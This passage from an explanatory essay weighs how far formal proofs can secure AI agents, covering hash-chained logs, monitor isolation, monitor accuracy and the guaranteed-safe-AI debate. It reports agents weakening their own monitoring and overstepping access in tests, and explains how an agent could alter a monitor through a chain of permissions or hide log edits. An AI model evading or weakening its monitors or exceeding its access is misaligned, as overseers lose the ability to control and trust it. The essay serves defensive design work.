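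Sistla and colleagues give no figure for Tether's overhead, but they report that tracing system calls slowed their experiments and suggest a faster tracing method. In random testing, Cedar's Rust code took a median of 10 microseconds to decide a request, but Cedar is given the request and doesn't have to run a command to find out what the command does.

### A log with a chain of hashes

A program can add entries to an append-only log but can't change or remove them. The invariant for the logging code is that after any operation, the old log is still the beginning of the new one. A logger that never wrote anything would satisfy this invariant, so the specification should also require an entry for every action, written before the action takes effect.

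Such a proof says nothing about somebody who edits the log file with another program. A chain of hashes can make those edits visible. A hash function turns any data into a number of fixed length, and the logger computes each new hash from the previous hash and the new entry. As a toy example, take entries that are numbers, start from 0, multiply the previous hash by 31, add the entry and keep the last three digits:

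| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 31 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 012 |
| 30 | 31 × 12 + 30 = 402 | 402 |
| 45 | 31 × 402 + 45 = 12,507 | 507 |

An auditor stores the last hash, 507, and the number of entries on a separate machine. If an agent changes the 30 to 20, the second hash becomes 392 and the last one becomes 197, so the auditor notices. With this toy function, the agent could hide the edit by also changing the 45 to 355, because 31 × 392 + 355 is 12,507 again. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same hash.

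The theorem is that if two logs have the same number of entries and the same last hash, either they are identical or they reveal a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. The proof works backwards from the last entry. If the last entries differ, or the hashes just before them differ, then two different inputs have produced the same last hash. If both match, the same argument applies one entry earlier, and so on back to the first. Collisions must exist because there are more possible inputs than hashes, so the guarantee depends on the assumption that nobody can find one.

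The hash chain's protection also depends on the auditor's saved copy of a hash. An agent that can rewrite the whole file can recompute every hash after its edit, or cut off the last few entries, and the chain will still look valid unless it is compared with that copy. The chain doesn't protect entries written since the auditor last saved a hash. It also doesn't ensure that entries are informative. A log may accurately record that an agent ran a script but omit what the script did.

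### No route to the monitor

All these controls fail if an agent can change them, and OpenAI reported in 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to supervise them. Sistla and colleagues assume, without proving it, that an agent can't alter Tether. The property that needs a proof is:

```
for every state that the agent's available actions can lead to:
    the monitor's program, rules and settings are unchanged, and
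    no action of the agent takes effect without the monitor's approval
```

The last line covers an agent that crashes the monitor or switches it off. The agent's actions then stop too, because they need the monitor's approval.

Checking the agent's permissions one at a time can't establish this property. Suppose a company has this configuration:

```
agent           may edit    the build script
build service   runs        the build script
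build service   may edit    the monitor's settings
```

The agent isn't allowed to edit the monitor's settings directly, but it can add a line to the build script that makes the build service change them. A policy check has to follow such chains of permissions, just as the reachability check on a sandbox's network follows connections. It would then find that the agent can change the settings indirectly, which violates the property. Removing the build service's permission to edit the settings would fix this.

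A permission anywhere in the system could complete such a chain, so the check has to cover the whole configuration. That includes scheduled jobs, file links, passwords the agent can read, and the right to change permissions. Every proposed configuration change needs the same check before it takes effect.

Tether's proofs cover part of this. Under the tested policy, no sequence of allowed actions can change a protected system file, apart from listed exceptions, and an operator could add the monitor's files to the protected list. But the theorem doesn't cover a build service on another machine. Somebody would have to add that service to the model, and the proof would still pass if they forgot.

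### Measuring a monitor's accuracy

When the monitor is an AI model, a proof can show that every action reaches the monitor, that each verdict applies to the action the model examined, and that a refusal stops the action. It can't show that the verdicts are right, because harm has no precise definition. For example, an agent may edit a payment program it has permission to edit. Whether the change is a repair or a back door depends on what the program is for and what its owners want.

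Developers therefore measure accuracy on examples already labelled by people, and the result depends on the examples. With its default rules, Auto Mode stopped 97.9% of the attacks and blocked 5.7% of the harmless runs in one of Tether's two benchmarks. In the other, it stopped 86.9% of the attacks and blocked 35.3% of the harmless runs. Sistla and colleagues also found that Auto Mode could give different verdicts on the same run and that it missed attacks hidden inside scripts.

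Even if a monitor stops all of 344 randomly chosen attacks, it could still miss up to about 0.9% of attacks of that kind, at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent trying to evade the monitor also doesn't have to choose its attacks at random, and can look for the kind that gets through.

False alarms need measuring as well, because attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs are attacks, and that a monitor blocks all of them but also blocks 4.7% of the harmless runs. It will block about 480 runs, of which about 470 are harmless. A reviewer will find only about one attack per 48 blocked runs, and may start approving them without reading them carefully.

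## How much of AI safety can proofs about code carry?

A proof can show that every action of an AI agent reaches a monitor, but not that the monitor's verdicts are right. Researchers disagree about how far proofs could get past that limit. In the most ambitious programme, guaranteed safe AI, researchers want to prove that an AI system's actions won't cause serious harm in the world. Such a proof needs a mathematical description of the harm and how it comes about, which nobody has for most harms. Other researchers want proofs only about the software around the model, and would rely on testing and monitoring for the model's behaviour. Amazon's isolation engine shows that proofs about the surrounding software are possible for a product in use.

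### World model, specification and verifier

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AI of human level or above. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues divided the task into three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
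- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.

A proof about TimSort has the same parts, but its world model contains only the rules of Java. The new programme would need models of things like power grids. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme in this field, suggests specifications that limit the added risk of harm compared with doing nothing:

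```
for every situation w that the world model allows:
    P(harm in w if the AI acts) - P(harm in w if it does nothing) <= limit
```

Suppose an AI proposes a plan for running a power grid tonight. In the world model, the chance of a blackout is 0.10% without the plan and 0.12% with it. If the limit on added risk is 0.05 percentage points, the plan passes. But if the model leaves out a heatwave that will push up demand, the real risk may be far higher, even though the proof contains no mistake.

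### Can anyone write the first two parts?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson compares guaranteed safe AI to structural engineers' use of mathematical models, for example to estimate what a bridge can bear. He objects that guaranteed safe AI goes far beyond such methods by adding a formal specification of safety and expecting very strong guarantees. A proof about symbols applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it. For the AI harms that people fear most, the symbols would have to describe human bodies or whole societies, including their present state.

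Some machines make DNA to order. To prove that such a machine never makes a sequence that could start an epidemic, somebody would need a model that predicts from any sequence what the resulting organism would do in a human body and how it would spread. Biologists have no such model. Proving that the machine refuses every sequence on a list is much easier, but that proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

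Omohundro replied in the discussion of Dickson's post that people should design systems so that their safety can be proved. Omohundro also expects AI to produce such systems, complete with proofs, quickly and cheaply, and points out that a proof about a physical system doesn't always require simulating it. One of Omohundro's examples is a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on an ideal spring. Its energy never changes, which limits how far it can travel. For a weight of 1 kilogram and a spring of stiffness 4, with x for the distance from the middle in metres and v for the speed:

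```
energy  =  v²/2 + 2x²
start:     x = 0.3, v = 0.8      energy = 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5
always:    2x² <= 0.5            so x is never more than 0.5 from the middle
```

The energy is an invariant, like the one in Hoare's division program, so a proof can cover all future time without tracing the weight's path. This answers the worry that the world is too complicated to simulate step by step, but not Dickson's main objection. The equation leaves out friction, which doesn't matter here because friction only removes energy. It also leaves out the possibility that somebody pushes the weight, which could carry it past the limit.

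Other critics cite mathematical limits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verifier is limited by a mismatch between what its formal system can describe and how much information a particular case contains, and that more computing power doesn't help. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

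Such results rule out a verifier that works for every system, but they don't show that any particular system is impossible to verify. No method can decide for every program whether it will stop, yet the proof that binary search stops takes only a few lines. Omohundro's advice to design systems with proof in mind therefore works well for a permission checker, which engineers can keep simple. It is harder to follow for a language model, because its weights come from training rather than from an engineer's design.

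### A change of course in Britain

Ammann's programme belongs to ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", which would let an AI act only with a proof that it met the specification. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building general tools for modelling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to the unexpectedly fast progress of frontier AI.

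The change doesn't settle the argument with Dickson, because neither reason is that world models proved impossible to write. The programme still funds theory for modelling physical systems, but its first applications are now much closer to the narrower position.

### Why a chatbot is harder than a sorting routine

A neural network is not beyond mathematics. Its weights are fixed numbers, and its outputs follow from them by arithmetic. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) covers many methods for proving properties of trained networks, and names soundness, precision and scalability as the difficulties. One family of methods tracks ranges of values instead of single values. A tiny example shows how it loses precision:

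```
input x:                   between 0.4 and 0.6
unit A outputs x:          between 0.4 and 0.6
unit B outputs x:          between 0.4 and 0.6
final output A - B:        between -0.2 and 0.2
```

The true output is always 0, but a tool that tracks only the ranges can't establish that A and B are equal. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything useful. More precise methods need more computation.

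Even a perfect tool would need something to prove. The features that made library code provable are mostly missing from a language model:

| Feature | Sorting routine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Short specification | the output is in order and is a permutation of the input | nobody has a precise definition of a harmful answer |
| Understandable state | runs, buckets and positions | billions of weights, most with no known individual meaning |
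| Clear interface | an array of numbers | almost any text |
| Simple reference | a slow sorting program | people's judgement, which varies |

The same explanation of how to pick a lock may help a locksmith or a burglar. To separate the two cases, a specification would have to describe who is asking and what they will do next, which the program can't observe.

A network that controls a machine is a better candidate, because its goal can be stated in physical terms, such as keeping a power grid's frequency within a range. Ammann doubts that a direct proof will always be feasible even there, and proposes having AI search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. One kind is a Lyapunov function, which shows that a system settles down, much as a variant shows that a loop ends.

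### What the narrower position gives up

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) said that verifying an AI system end to end might be impossible, but that verifying components, especially hardware, might be feasible. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that agents may act in ways people can't fully monitor, or may attack the systems they run on, and that a proof removes whole classes of flaws at once.

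A proof is especially useful against an opponent cleverer than the defenders because, as *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* points out, it can rule out attacks that nobody anticipated. For example, the reachability check on a sandbox's network covers every path the rules allow, including paths that no engineer thought of. The check still depends on a complete model of the network.

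In return, the narrower position gives up any guarantee about what an AI does through channels it is allowed to use, such as giving bad medical advice, telling a persuasive lie, or putting a back door in a program it has permission to edit. *AI Security Priorities* accepts that verification can't eliminate all risks but expects it to secure a substantial portion of the vulnerable components.

Blocking forbidden actions also doesn't guarantee a good result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that monitoring agents as they run is the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but that its guarantees reach only one or a few steps ahead. In one of the studies, a system intercepted most unsafe actions, but agents still didn't reliably complete their tasks safely. For example, if an agent cancels a customer's flight and is then blocked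 from booking the replacement, the customer is left without a flight even though the agent has done nothing forbidden.

### What "formally verified" should tell a buyer

Keles is optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified". A bug report is easier to trust because it describes one failure that another person can examine, while a proof depends on definitions and models that are much harder to review. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a well-defined job, and a user interface to the seat, for which no formula exists. In an AI system, the permission checker is like the engine and the model's conversation is like the seat.

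The comparison with bug reports is a little unfair to proofs, since a bug report shows only that a bug exists. Testing offers nothing as easy to review when the claim is that no bugs remain. Keles is still right to demand that people state what they proved and what they trusted. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) takes a similar view, treating a proof's stated limits as the conditions that make it meaningful. A buyer learns much more from "no virtual machine can read another's memory, if the processor works as modelled" than from "verified sandbox".

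### Where to spend the effort first

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, unless a funder wants to gamble on much better AI tools. Its cost estimate assumes that effort grows with the square of the code's length, and starts from seL4's 20 person-years for about 10,000 lines:

```
person-years  =  20 × (lines / 10,000)²  /  speed-up from AI
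```

| Program | Lines | Person-years without AI | With a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 50,000 | 500 | 50 |
| SQLite, a database | 156,000 | about 4,900 | about 490 |
| Linux | 40 million | 320 million | 32 million |

These figures are probably too high for many proofs today. They rest on one hand-written proof of full functional correctness, and AI has already verified the Linux kernel's version of zlib, another of the suggested candidates. The advice to start small still makes sense, because people have to review the specification and persuade others to use the verified code. miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections, took ten years to develop, but few people adopted it. Its interface differs from that of the popular OpenSSL, so developers would have to rewrite their applications to use it.

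*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* also proposes funding a fellowship to train specialists quickly. This looks more useful now that AI can write proofs, because somebody still has to judge the theorems. The essay would also direct help to products whose makers have little incentive to secure them, such as industrial control systems and the software of small banks and hospitals.

Verification competes for money mainly with using AI to find and fix bugs, which works on programs too large to verify. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in a month. Galois, which is paid to do verification work, argues that defenders who rely on patching will lose because an attacker needs only one bug they missed. It calls a proof "the last patch you need", which is too strong because people keep finding bugs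 next to verified code. Galois is also running a more modest test, *High Voltage*, with the company Math, Inc. and funding from the research organisation RAND. The two companies will try to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux's code for WireGuard, which sets up encrypted connections.

The same reasoning favours verifying permission checkers, network rules and the code that connects an approval to an action, because many AI agents can share them. Developers can also simplify the system before verifying it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes that sites for running AI models have minimal features, fixed software and limited connections, and use formal methods for their most critical components. RAND acknowledges that these restrictions make the sites unsuitable for general use.

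### How much harm has to cross a boundary?

Both sides agree that a proof is only as good as its model and specification, which people must review. They also agree that verified components are worth having and that monitoring remains necessary. Even Ammann's programme includes monitors that check whether the world still behaves as its model predicts.

What divides them is an empirical question: how much of the serious harm AI could do would require crossing a boundary that somebody can define exactly? The incidents of 2026 give a little evidence:

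| Incident | Relevant property | Could somebody have specified it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models entered real systems during Anthropic's tests | the agent can reach only approved machines | yes |
| OpenAI's agents weakened their monitoring | the agent can't change its monitor | yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 misused approved internet access in a UK test | the agent does nothing online that it shouldn't | only in part |

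A larger count of this kind would help, especially if people wrote the properties down before they knew about the incidents. It would still favour the narrower position somewhat, because a break-in leaves clearer traces than bad advice. It also wouldn't include the catastrophes that most concern Tegmark and Omohundro, which haven't happened.

Omohundro proposes provable limits on an AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself. These limits would help most if a dangerous AI needed more computers, or copies of itself elsewhere, before it could do great damage. Even if they held, they would not stop an AI that could do the damage through work people had asked it to do.
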